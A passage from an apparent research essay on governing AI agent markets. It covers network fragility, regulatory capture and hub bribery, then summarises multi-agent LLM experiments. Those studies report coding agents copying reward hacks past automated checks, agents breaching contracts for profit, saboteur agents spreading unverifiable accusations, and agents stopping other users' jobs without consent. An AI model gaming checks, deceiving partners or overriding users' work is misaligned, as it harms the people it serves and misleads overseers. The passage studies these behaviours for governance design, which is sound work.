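Hubs can also arise without anyone planning them. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two simulated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, links join random pairs, so most nodes have a similar number of links. The second grows one node at a time, and each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. This produces a few hubs with very many links, while the large majority of nodes have only a few. Physicists call such a network scale-free because the share of nodes with k links follows a power law, here proportional to 1/k³.

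The researchers then deleted nodes and measured the average length of the shortest path between those that remained. When 5% of the nodes in the scale-free network failed at random, the average path stayed the same, because nearly all of the lost nodes had few links. Deleting the 5% with the most links doubled it. The scale-free network broke into small fragments after losing about 18% of its nodes, starting with the best-connected. The random network broke up after losing about 28%, and the order of removal made little difference.

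A map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes behaved similarly. Deleting 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average path length, but deleting the 2.5% with the most links more than tripled it. When about 3% of the most-linked nodes were deleted, the network broke into disconnected pieces.

Agent infrastructure could easily grow like this, because a new agent has good reason to join whichever registry most other agents already use. The resulting system would withstand everyday failures, but its excellent reliability record would be almost no evidence of how it would perform under a deliberate attack.

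The simulations are sound, but they apply poorly to the Internet. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The “robust yet fragile” nature of the Internet*, compared several networks that had exactly the same distribution of links per node but were arranged differently. In one, the best-connected nodes sat in the middle and held the network together. In another, modeled on a real academic network called Abilene, they sat at the edge, where each served many slow users, while the core was a mesh of fast routers with few links each. Real networks look much more like the second because a router's limited capacity prevents it from giving many connections high speed at once.

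The Abilene-like network could carry over 100 times as much traffic. Losing one of its best-connected routers cut off only that router's own users, and even after heavy damage it outperformed the other network with no damage. The number of links a node has is therefore a poor guide to how much depends on it. *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* (2019) reached a similar conclusion by rewiring three maps of the Internet and simulating attacks.

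Another problem is that each node on the map stands for a whole network, such as an Internet provider. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* questions what it would mean to "attack and disable" a provider in a graph of business relationships.

Researchers also disagree about how common scale-free networks are. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 network data sets and found that 4% met their strictest definition and 49% met none of their definitions. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) allows for impurities in real data and concludes that such networks are not rare. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks that better terminology would settle much of the argument. The disagreement matters little here, because a registry that every agent must consult is a single point of failure however connections are distributed among the other nodes.

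Doyle and colleagues draw a distinction that is more useful for governing agents, between parts that "fail off" by disappearing and parts that "fail on" by continuing to run but misbehaving. The Internet copes well with parts that fail off because its protocols route traffic around them, but the same protocols spread the damage from parts that fail on. Agents could get through a registry's outage by using saved copies of recent credentials. If an attacker hijacked the registry, however, every agent that checked credentials properly would receive false ones.

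### Capture

The classic account of capture is George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), although it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture" (Carrigan and Coglianese, *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*). Stigler borrowed from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group organises more easily than a large, scattered one (ProMarket, 2021).

Suppose a marketplace is considering a rule that would bring ten large sellers $10,000 each and cost 100,000 buyers $2 each. The rule destroys value, since the buyers lose $200,000 in total and the sellers gain only $100,000. But each seller gains enough to pay for a lobbyist, and no buyer will spend an afternoon opposing the rule to save $2, so the marketplace hears only from the sellers and adopts it.

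Stigler went too far in claiming that industries acquire regulation "as a rule" and that it mainly serves their benefit. Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his 1971 article, and his former student Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), calls its captured regulator "overstated but highly provocative". Stigler's argument about concentrated and scattered interests still holds, but it describes a pressure on regulators and does not show that they always give in. AI agents might weaken that pressure, because an agent can read every proposed rule and object on its principal's behalf at almost no cost.

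Laffont and Tirole modeled what it takes to resist the pressure in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988; journal version 1991). In their model, a legislature sets the terms for a monopoly and relies on an agency for information. If the firm's costs are low, it wants to hide them so that it can keep the difference as profit. The agency sometimes discovers the true costs, and can then either report them or accept a bribe and claim to have found nothing.

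Suppose an honest report would cost the firm $1 million, and that giving the agency $1 of benefit costs the firm $2, because bribes are risky and often have to take an awkward form, such as a future job. The firm can then offer the agency at most $500,000 of benefit, so a reward of $500,000 for an honest report is enough. In general, if the firm's stake is S and each $1 of benefit costs it $(1 + λ), the reward must be at least S/(1 + λ). Laws that make bribery harder raise λ and so reduce the reward needed.

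Because rewards are expensive, the legislature in the model also reduces what a low-cost firm can gain by posing as a high-cost one. It does this by giving high-cost firms a weaker incentive to cut their costs. Similarly, a marketplace for agents could cap the size of the deals that a single credential unlocks, though this would turn away some good large deals.

Laffont and Tirole find that rival lobbies may add to each other's pressure on a regulatory agency instead of cancelling it out. If production causes pollution, the firm wants the legislature uninformed because it makes more profit that way, and local environmentalists want the same because an uninformed legislature settles for lower output. Consumers have no such power in the model, because they want the truth to come out and the agency can be paid only to withhold it. An AI registry or arbiter could also be paid to make false statements,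 so the model probably understates the risk of capture for hubs whose statements nobody else can check.

### What an honest hub has to lose

Milgrom and colleagues also consider a dishonest judge. The judge threatens to report a non-existent unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. In the equilibrium they construct, a trader who pays once will face the same demand in every later round. Such a trader has no future profits left to protect, so he would pay, cheat his next partner and stop trading. With the fee of 0.2 and the payoffs used earlier, this earns him at most 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. If he refuses, he loses one round of trade and then earns 0.8 per round as before. Refusing is at least as good if

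0.8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.8,

or δ ≥ 0.69, compared with 0.56 when the judge is honest. The judge then collects no bribe and loses a fee, so the threat does not pay.

Bribes from actual cheaters are harder to prevent. A trader with an unpaid judgment can pay the judge to hide it, cheat again and share the 1.8. Both gain, and the next victim cannot tell that the record was false. Milgrom and colleagues think this is probably the most difficult case and leave it unsolved.

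A hub that handles many deals has more future fees to lose if it is caught cheating. Suppose it handles 1,000 deals per period, earns a fee of 1 on each and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its future fees are worth 1,000 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9,000 today. If customers always discover cheating and then leave, the hub does better to refuse any bribe below 9,000. If they discover it with probability q, that threshold falls to 9,000q, or 900 when q is 10%. The threat of prosecution or the operator's moral scruples would raise these thresholds. If customers have nowhere else to go, the hub loses no fees even when everybody knows that it cheats.

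Growth helps against some bribes. With 10,000 deals, the hub has 90,000q at stake, while a seller who wants one false ruling will pay no more for it than before. But a bribe can also buy a biased ranking that affects every deal. If one period of bias is worth b per deal to the briber, the hub does better to refuse as long as

1,000b < 9,000q, or b < 9q,

and the number of deals cancels out. When q is 10%, a purely self-interested hub would sell any bias worth more than 0.9 per deal. If the average deal is worth 100, that is less than 1% of the price, and a bias this small could be very hard to detect. A hub might also favour its own operator in the same way, without any bribe, and experimenters have begun to test how language models behave under a host that cheats.

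Customers can strengthen the hub's incentive to be honest by paying a higher fee. Doubling the fee doubles the stake to 18,000q but costs customers another 1,000 every period.

### Ways to keep a hub honest

Customers can leave a hub that fails or is captured if it has rivals. AFRINIC, the registry of internet addresses for Africa, has no competitor in its region, so its members could not simply switch when litigation left it without a working board. According to Ogilvie's *Medieval Champagne Fairs*, business did move away from the fairs once rulers stopped offering their services to everyone and reserved them for privileged groups.

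Competition has drawbacks, though. Dishonest parties will look for the most lenient hub, and if each hub can vouch for anyone, every new rival gives attackers another way in. Competition also cuts fees, so although customers can punish a dishonest hub more easily, the punishment is milder. If the fee in the example falls from 1 to 0.5, the hub has only 4,500q to lose.

Public logs raise q, the chance of detection. If publishing every decision increases it from 10% to 50%, the hub in the example should refuse bribes of up to 4,500 instead of 900. But somebody has to read the logs, and publishing them may expose trade secrets. Huang and colleagues point out that a rival can use an AI system's full reasoning to copy the model, so they split the reasoning into segments to prevent any auditor from reconstructing the whole. A log also shows only that the hub made a decision, not that the decision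 was right.

Splitting a hub's powers makes a bribe less useful. If a fraud needs help from both the registry and the arbiter, and each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that both are corrupt is 0.01%. But if honest business also needs both, and each is down 1% of the time, that business stops about 2% of the time. The split also achieves little if the same company pays for both the registry and the arbiter.

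A right of appeal also lowers the value of a bribe, because a ruling is worth little if a second body will probably overturn it. But honest winners have to wait longer for their money, and rich parties can afford more appeals than poor ones. The parties also still have to trust somebody, because the last body to hear a case is a hub with nobody above it.

### Lessons from international institutions

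*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of international institutions to weigh similar trade-offs for governments. One advantage of a central body is that it has more political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, has so much that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of clashing with it. A central body is also cheaper to take part in, because governments and civil society groups don't have to send people to dozens of separate meetings.

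Central bodies are also slow to set up and adapt. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on a round of tariff cuts in 8 months, but the round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months. Central bodies must also choose between strict rules and wide membership. For example, negotiators of the Paris climate agreement weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join.

The remaining two depend on design. Parties that can choose between forums may pick one that can't enforce its rules, but they can also leave a deadlocked one, as campaigners against landmines did before obtaining a ban elsewhere. Separate bodies may also coordinate without a centre. Many trade treaties eventually merged into the WTO, although this took decades.

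Cihon and colleagues think powerful parties can capture either a single central body or a system of many bodies. A single body is cheaper to lobby, but when there are many, only powerful parties can afford to send representatives to all of them. It is hard to say which effect would be larger among AI agents. Attending one more forum may take an agent almost no effort, which would help weaker parties, but only if the forums admit them.

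They also argue that a decentralised system fails completely only if all of its parts break at once. This again assumes that the parts fail independently, which is too optimistic if they share software, funding or a model. Their evidence is chosen examples from treaties among at most a couple of hundred states, so we can infer little from them about how often each effect would occur among millions of agents. The examples are more persuasive on the danger of locking in a bad design, which they call "a fate worse than fragmentation", because an ineffective central body can block better ones.

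One suggested safeguard is a sunset clause, which closes an institution after a fixed time unless its members renew it. But a hub that expects to close soon has less to lose by cheating. In the bribery example, if the hub's discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the amount it stands to lose falls from 9,000q to 1,000q. A sunset clause therefore works better if the hub can count on renewal as long as it behaves well.

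## Experiments that give agents contracts, mediators, reputation or repetition

The enforcement models assume that players calculate correctly. Language models often miscalculate, so researchers have begun giving them contracts, mediators and reputation records and measuring how often they cooperate.

Tewolde and colleagues ran the broadest comparison and also proved that each of these mechanisms can support cooperation in theory. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without extended reasoning. They prompted each model to maximise its own points and labelled the actions A0 and A1, which made it harder to recall the textbook answer to a famous game. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

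One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier. The other three work as follows:

- In the public goods game, each of three players can put 1 point into a pot. The pot grows by half and the players share it equally, so a contributor gets back only half a point of its own money.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Undercutting the other seller by 1 pays until both prices reach 2.
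- In the trust game, one player decides whether to entrust more money to a second, who decides at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

In the traveler's dilemma, the sellers cooperate by both keeping their price at 5. Their customers would consider this collusion, so a high score in that game is not clearly desirable.

Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds. Reputation used the same probability and three-round memory, but partners changed every round. One version of reputation showed each player its new partner's recent record. The other also showed the records of that partner's past partners, and of their partners in turn.

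For mediation and contracts, the players wrote the terms themselves, and each player began by proposing a design. A mediator design listed the action the mediator would take for each possible number of players who delegated to it. A contract design set the number of points that anyone choosing a given action would receive from the other players or give to them. The players then voted for all the designs they approved of, and the design with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. A contract took effect only if every player then signed it.

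In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, awarding 1 point for cooperating and charging 1 for defecting is enough to make cooperation the better choice.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 is the payoff if everybody cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four games | All four, after selection |
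|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

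Without a mechanism, the agents cooperated little, and most of that cooperation came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that cooperated about half the time outside the public goods game. Contracts were the only mechanism to score above 0.7 in every game. Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but recovered only about a third of the possible gains in the other two games. In the public goods game, a player can punish a free-rider only by withholding its own contribution, which hurts the other contributor just as much.

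Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. Both models also sometimes handled contracts badly and lost points. GPT-4o averaged 0.45 under contracts, while Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14. Scores can exceed 1 because contracts transfer points between players. A contract that all parties sign freely can therefore still favour the principal with the better model.

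The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to models that earn more. It starts with equal shares of the six models and runs for 1,000 steps. With no mechanism, selection removes the more cooperative models. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it removes the models that cooperate badly, and cooperation becomes almost complete. This is encouraging, but the simulation included only six general-purpose models, none of them built to exploit the others.

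Tewolde and colleagues found that a group often needed only one player to draft a well-designed proposal, because the others usually recognised its quality and voted for it. This supports using standard terms, since one competent author could write them for many pairs of agents.

### Why reputation did badly

Reputation was the weakest mechanism in the experiment, even though well-informed strangers can in theory cooperate as easily as old partners, and a continuation probability of 0.8 is more than high enough for this. The version with more information did worse than the one with less. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent gained nothing by cooperating.

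The form of the record may explain part of this. Each player received a nested list of its partner's earlier matches and those of the partner's past partners, and had to work out who had cheated and who had only punished a cheat. The law merchant's customers, by contrast, needed to learn only whether a trader had an unpaid judgment. Tewolde and colleagues leave reputation systems with explicit social norms to future work. Their result is therefore evidence against giving strangers raw logs, but it provides little evidence about a hub that turns the logs into a verdict.

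### A market with hostile agents

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a wider set of mechanisms in a barter market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make one of three goods, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gained 3 from each unit it consumed of the other two. It could trade with seven to nine neighbours, send them messages, broadcast to everyone and look up its past dealings with each partner. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and sending nothing back.

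Each run lasted 200 rounds. Four hostile agents programmed always to defect joined in round 51, 4 more in round 101 and 8 more in round 151, after which they made up 16 of the 34 agents. The table gives the honest agents' average utility, added up over each set of 50 rounds.

| Condition | What it adds to communication | Rounds 1–50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | 151–200 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
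| Mediation | A mediator carries out any trade that both sides delegate | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Network rewiring | Agents see reputation scores and can drop or add neighbours | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance | An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends agents | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Nothing | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Pairs can sign contracts with a penalty of 6 for breach | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
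| Global reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Judicial | Victims pay 1 to complain; guilty agents pay 5 and victims get 3 | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Costly sanctions | An agent can spend 1 to make another lose 3 | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

Honest agents earned 29% more with mediation than with communication alone, and the gap widened as hostile agents joined. Delegation was free, and neither side could defect on a trade that both had delegated. But the prompt called delegation "your strongest tool against defection", and the instructions for proposing a mediator gave a sensible design as the sample answer. Some of mediation's success may therefore come from agents following the prompt.

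The automatic regulator is the closest thing in the study to a central arbiter. It raised total utility by only 7% but produced by far the most equal outcome. The market's Gini coefficient, where 0 means complete equality, was 0.07 with the regulator and 0.22 with the mediator.

The court and the sanctions did worse than communication alone even in the first 50 rounds, before any hostile agent had arrived. Ng and Shen say this is because fees discouraged complaints and agents left the cost of punishing to others. That can't be the whole explanation, because an unused court should leave traders no worse off than no court, and these traders lost about a third of their utility. Perhaps they wasted resources accusing one another, or traded less for fear of being accused.

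Chance is another possible explanation, since Ng and Shen ran each condition only once. Their second set of experiments gives some idea of how much results might vary by chance. They replaced the simple hostile agents in the mediation market with language-model saboteurs and wrote six successive versions of the saboteurs' prompt. The first version raised honest agents' utility by 14%, the next four reduced it by 2% to 7%, and the last reduced it by 13.3%. Ng and Shen suggest that the first saboteurs accidentally brought extra trade. But if the 14% gain was due to chance, then chance can change utility about as much as the most effective saboteurs did. Mediation's lead over communication alone is about twice that size, so it is more believable than the exact order of the conditions in the middle of the table.

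The best attack used private messages that cited a real trade and added an accusation nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving better offers for somebody else. The saboteurs also sent bait offers. Over rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. But the market did not collapse, and honest agents still gained on average in every round.

The saboteurs also had instructions to vote for mediator rules that would force bad trades through. But agents voted on the rules at the start of the session, 50 rounds before the first saboteurs joined, so it is unclear whether the saboteurs ever had a vote. A real mediator would be vulnerable to this kind of capture if its users could change its rules.

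### Why contracts won one comparison and lost the other

Contracts ranked first in Tewolde and colleagues' games but fifth in Ng and Shen's market. Agents in that market made only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. They drew up 4,817 contracts, rejected 723 and let 725 expire without a reply. Of the 3,330 that came due, the parties breached 708, or 21%, even though the software charged a penalty for every breach. Some breaches may have come from hostile agents, and others from agents that had promised goods they did not have.

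The studies differ most obviously in how much negotiation they required. In the games, players voted to choose one contract for the whole game. In the market, each pair needed a new proposal, review and signature for each deal, and agents could refuse at every step. Ng and Shen report that agents saw the penalty as a risk, and that agents that had lost something through a breach became even less willing to sign.

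Agents in the market also had less to gain from signing. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, refusing the contract means almost certain defection. Ng and Shen's agents could refuse and still trade with neighbours they knew, because the communication-only condition already included repeated dealings, memory and public warnings. For two honest neighbours, a contract added paperwork to protect against cheating that was unlikely to happen.

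The choice of model may matter too. DeepSeek-V3 dates from 2024, like GPT-4o, which also did poorly with contracts.

In the market, contracts compared better with communication alone when there were many cheats. As hostile agents joined, utility per 50 rounds fell from 318 to 283 under communication alone but rose from 271 to 287 under contracts. The final difference is far too small to rely on after a single run, but the trend makes sense, because contracts burden honest neighbours and become more useful as the share of cheats grows.

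Pairs can also do well with contracts they negotiate themselves. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had two agents cross a small board where entering each square takes a chip of a particular colour. Neither agent starts with chips of the other's colour, so they have to trade chips or promise them for each other's later moves. The agents could negotiate a contract before play. In some versions a program enforced the contract, and in another a judge model read the whole negotiation and decided which moves the contract covered. They found that such contracts can produce better joint results than ordinary trading. A single contract lasted the whole game, which suggests that the trouble in the market came from negotiating thousands of times, and that letting pairs write their own terms did little harm.

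If so, Ng and Shen's market experiment tested a standing rule against case-by-case bargaining as much as it tested mediators against contracts. Agents voted once on the mediator's rules and then only had to delegate. A standard contract signed by every agent in advance might have worked just as well, but Ng and Shen did not test one.

### Contracts without enforcement

In both comparisons, software collected every payment the contracts required, and the mediators were simple programs that followed a published plan. So no agent had to deal with a debtor who refused to pay or a mediator that cheated, for example by taking bribes.

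Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested contracts without automatic enforcement. Agents acting as a catering customer and a supplier negotiated a contract in ordinary language, then carried it out over several weeks while prices changed, food spoiled and some deliveries went missing. Agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. They did so for extra profit, even when the contracts were made easier to keep.

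When prompts told the agents not to defect, or described institutional incentives against defecting, the rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents earned considerably less. So a principal can make its own agent much more honest without any hub. But a principal that profits from breaches has little reason to do this, and the other party can't easily check whether it has.

The agents also had trouble writing good contracts when the future was uncertain. In one highly unpredictable setting, only 3 of 9 model pairings negotiated contracts that benefited both sides, and agents did not add clauses for contingencies unless prompted. An arbiter would have to settle many situations that such contracts don't cover.

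### Paying to punish

Agents could also do without an arbiter if they were willing to spend their own resources on punishing offenders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, using 15-round games with seven agents each. In each round, an agent chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to the chosen group's common pot. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either took three from another member or gave that member one.

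The models without extended reasoning contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents free-rode, which the study defines as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The highest contributor, Llama-3.3-70B, slightly exceeded the 18.3 tokens people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same design. OpenAI's reasoning models did worse. Agents free-rode in 69% of cases with o1-mini and 51% with o1-preview. With o3-mini, the rate was 7% at the low reasoning setting, zero at medium and 30% at high, so more reasoning did not always mean more free-riding among these models. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at the high setting come from single runs.

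Sanctions can't restrain free-riders who avoid the group that uses them, and o1-mini's agents chose that group only 28% of the time. Even among agents that joined, every language model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people in the earlier experiment punished about 1.7 times for every reward they gave. Rewards encourage agents that already want to cooperate, but do much less to deter one that plans to take the money and leave. Costly sanctions also came last in Ng and Shen's market, so enforcement by volunteers has a poor record.

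These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap between reasoning and other models has since narrowed. Tewolde and colleagues found that newer models defected in one-off games whether or not they used reasoning. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models. But the instructions also differed, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no explicit goal, while Tewolde and colleagues told theirs to maximise points. GPT-4o never free-rode in the first study but did so about 80% of the time in the second study's public goods game. The comparison is rough because that game had a single round and no sanctions, but a principal's instructions may matter as much as the model's ability to reason.

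### Cheating that spreads

Agents may also break rules because they have seen others do it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer. The rules forbade writing code to fit particular tests, so an honest agent could only fail the test or report it.

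In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were honest. Among the rest, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating was only 12% after three rounds.

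All of this happened on one of the two programming problems. No agent cheated on the other, so how far cheating spreads must depend heavily on the task. Every agent in the networks ran on the same OpenAI model. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw a teammate's successful cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time.

This contagion is very different from the one in Kandori's theory, where defection spreads as a punishment and the prospect of that punishment deters anyone from defecting first. Vaid's agents copied cheaters who had not harmed them, and their copying deterred nobody from cheating.

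Vaid's smaller experiments show how a hub that judges work can make the problem worse. Teams shared a record in which an automated check labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. After seeing a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Despite an honest agent's warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

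Correct judgments did not fully prevent agents from copying cheats. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Reputation systems also carry a risk that others will learn how to commit an offence from a shared record detailed enough to prove it. A hub could publish the offender's name and the verdict but keep the method private. Parties would then have to trust the hub's judgment without being able to check it.

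### From hundreds of agents to millions

Current experiments are much smaller than the populations that might need governing. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated consumer marketplace, runs 100 agents for 30 simulated days. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study social dilemmas among hundreds of agents in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

Results from small groups need not hold in larger ones. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that group size affected behaviour in a simple coordination game non-linearly, and that the effect varied by model. Above a critical size the outcomes became predictable, so it may be possible to forecast what large populations will do. But those outcomes may be bad. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested groups of 20 to 500 agents and concluded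 that larger groups are probably at least as likely as smaller ones to conform to a bad majority. Both studies are about shared opinions and conventions, so they do not show whether a contract or a mediator would keep working as the population grows.

Another gap is mixed populations of agents and people, which matter because the other party to an agent's deal is still usually a person. Researchers cannot simply use language models to play the people. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that a model reproduced some group-level patterns of human cooperation but not individual behavior.

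Most of the experiments also build in working institutions. The software gives every agent a fixed name, so a cheat can't return as a newcomer. It detects every defection and never has to interpret an ambiguous clause. In a real market, a hub or a pair of agents would have to provide these services. The experiments mostly measure whether agents use them well once they exist. This probably makes contracts in particular look more effective than they would be in a real market, since a contract between strangers is of little use if nobody can identify the debtor or collect the debt.

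Neither the agents nor their principals had real money at stake. Ng and Shen stopped after six versions of their attack, but a criminal who could profit from a seventh would keep going. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A fraud that succeeds in one deal out of 100,000 would probably not appear among the 12,563 trades in their busiest market. If a million agents each took part in one deal a day, with two agents to a deal, they would make 500,000 deals a day, and about five of these frauds would succeed.

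## Experiments with a central coordinator or host, honest and dishonest

The mediators in Tewolde and colleagues' games and in Ng and Shen's market were simple programs that followed a published plan. A hub can also be an AI agent that uses its own judgement on everybody's behalf. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single agent of this kind, which they call a coordinator, with teams in which every user had a separate agent. They tested five models on 77 scenarios of four types:

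- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget for AI computing that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers each want a fix included in a software release, but the shared testing machines cannot check every fix before the deadline.
- Urgent patients phone a fully booked clinic. For each one, an agent has to move a routine appointment and then rebook the patient who lost it.
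- Groups of 4 to 16 people order food or book a trip together, and one of them has a particular request that affects what the others can have.

Nobody in these scenarios is hostile. The users simply want different things from one limited resource.

In the budget task with Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, teams of agents that could message one another achieved 30%, and teams that could not send messages achieved 7%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the results were 32%, 12% and 2%. The coordinator also beat the messaging teams in the other three tasks, and in the group orders it honoured the particular request about twice as often.

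Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Large teams also spent more of their budget on jobs that never finished, as one would expect if nobody decides which jobs to drop.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about 4 to 7 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. So a group can gain when one member overrides the rest, though the users whose jobs it stops are unlikely to consider this safe.

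In the group orders, other agents nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before receiving it.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the coordinator. The coordinator could read every user's notes, which rival firms would not allow, and nobody gave it a reason to favour one user over another. The researchers also screened the clinic scenarios during development to ensure that a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time. The largest group had 52 agents, so the results provide little evidence about whether one coordinator could serve thousands.

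### Instructions instead of a coordinator

Teams without a leader did much better once they had common instructions. In the software task, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent the release manager's order of priority. Sonnet 5 agents succeeded only when they also had to immediately drop the lowest-priority fix. In the clinic, every agent had standing instructions not to send an urgent patient away with an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information about a patient even if another caller provided it, and to book before ending the call.

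| Task and model | Coordinator | Team | Team with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software release, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% | 96% |
| Software release, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% | 98% |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84% | 71% | 95% |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% | 92% |

The instructed teams beat the coordinator in all four rows, but the coordinator did not receive the same instructions and might have improved just as much. The last column also shows the best of several sets of instructions, and its software results come from only about five runs per scenario. The right instructions also depended on the model. Telling agents to drop the last fix rescued the Sonnet 5 teams but reduced the Opus 5 teams' score from 96% to 81%.

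Still, the results suggest that shared rules can replace some of what a hub does. In the software task, the agents coordinated the work themselves once they knew which fixes mattered most, but they still needed a hub, the release manager, to set that order.

A leader without good rules was less useful. In the hardest software scenario, adding a lead agent with no guidance cut the Opus 5 team's score from 65% to 38% and the Sonnet 5 team's from 55% to 44%. In the budget task, leads helped at every team size, and those told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight. But every lead there was told to put the budget where it would do the most good, while the coordinator's users asked it only to do its best for everyone.

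The best remedy for failed group orders was a rule in the ordering platform that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with this rule, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. Letting only a lead agent check out was hardly better than an unchanged rerun, at 47%. A central platform can therefore help by enforcing one step of a procedure, without judging anyone's request.

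*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap in teams whose members all work toward one goal. It built on *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which showed that teams of agents can meet business goals better than a single agent while following their developer's ethical guidelines less closely. In one task from *Aligning AI Teams*, a manager agent divided up the work of building a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's program, by about 59 percentage points. On a second task, the gap for the same model was only 3 points.

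The sepsis team already had a hub, a manager that assigned all the work to eight coders who could not contact one another. But the coders mostly kept to their own parts, and the team was less likely than a single agent to test the whole program or fix the harm it found. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a safety document written by the manager with a safety lead, a coder with authority to fix anything in the system. All the agents ran on Claude models and had no conflicting principals, so it is unclear whether competing firms would accept a safety lead that can change their work.

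### Fines against collusion

Dealing with collusion between sellers requires a hub that can see the whole market, and *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested one. Two firms, each run by a language model, made the same two products. In every round, each firm chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not communicate, but they could see past outputs and prices, and could collude by each specialising in one product.

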